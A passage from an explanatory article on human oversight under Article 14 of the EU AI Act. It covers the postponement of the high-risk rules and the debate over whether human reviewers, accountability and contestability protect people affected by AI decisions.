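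The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

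The new regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities. Standards matter a great deal for Article 14 because they could turn "effectively overseen" into something an engineer can test. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline*, which refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024. McClune still complained in *AI's human in the loop means you* (November 2026) that nobody says exactly how to provide or enforce the required oversight.

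Many systems will have longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A scan-reading tool first sold to private clinics in July 2028 could stay on the market for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

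Some decision support may fall outside the high-risk category. The European Union's new definition of a safety component is based partly on whether the system is meant to prevent or reduce risks, and the regulation's preamble excludes systems meant solely to assist users. A component still counts if its failure would endanger people, so an advisory tool's status may depend on what happens when its advice is wrong. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

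### Does a person in the loop protect anyone?

Some regulators doubt that requiring a human reviewer is the right approach. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported such doubts among executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The executives suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

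Suppose a bank uses AI to assess 10,000 loan applications a day. Having a person review each one for three minutes would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. If the bank hires ten people instead, each application gets under 30 seconds, but the bank can still report that a person approved every loan. A regulator who holds senior managers responsible for the results could ask for the error rate on a well-checked sample, which would be more informative than a record of approvals.

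Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is important but calls it an unreliable safeguard, arguing that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among professionals, developers and the people their decisions affect. If confident AI answers make a doctor less likely to consult colleagues, for example, the doctor may lose some of the expertise that oversight requires. Article 14 focuses on the system and its user, so evidence that satisfies it could miss this kind of loss.

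Ben Green, a critic of oversight rules for government algorithms, proposes shifting the burden of proof to institutions. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. The institution would therefore have to produce evidence while it could still decide against the system.

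Even so, accountability is one good reason to keep people involved, even if they don't catch most routine errors. Unlike software, a person with the power to change a decision can be made to explain and answer for it. This argument fails if the reviewer has no time or authority, because the organisation can then blame the reviewer even though no one was in control. Accountability also doesn't require a reviewer for every case, so the argument is compatible with the financial officials' position.

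Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, supports the power to override more directly. An applicant refused a loan because of a mistaken record needs to reach someone who can consider new information and reverse the decision. A bank could provide such a reviewer for disputed cases, and an auditor could measure how long reversals take and how often they are correct.

The best reason to keep a person present throughout is that people can handle unforeseen events. Pilots have prevented disasters after malfunctions for which they had no checklist, and Neogi and colleagues expect the new electric aircraft to depend on people in this way for the foreseeable future. The FAA warns manufacturers not to add too many protections against crew error, partly because they can stop a crew from using its judgement in situations that nobody predicted. But researchers have studied human failures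 much more than human successes, so there is little data on what makes such rescues possible. Simulations of faults that neither the crews nor their procedures anticipated could provide some of this data. They would test this ability better than the errors a reviewer sees every day, although no set of scenarios can represent every surprise.
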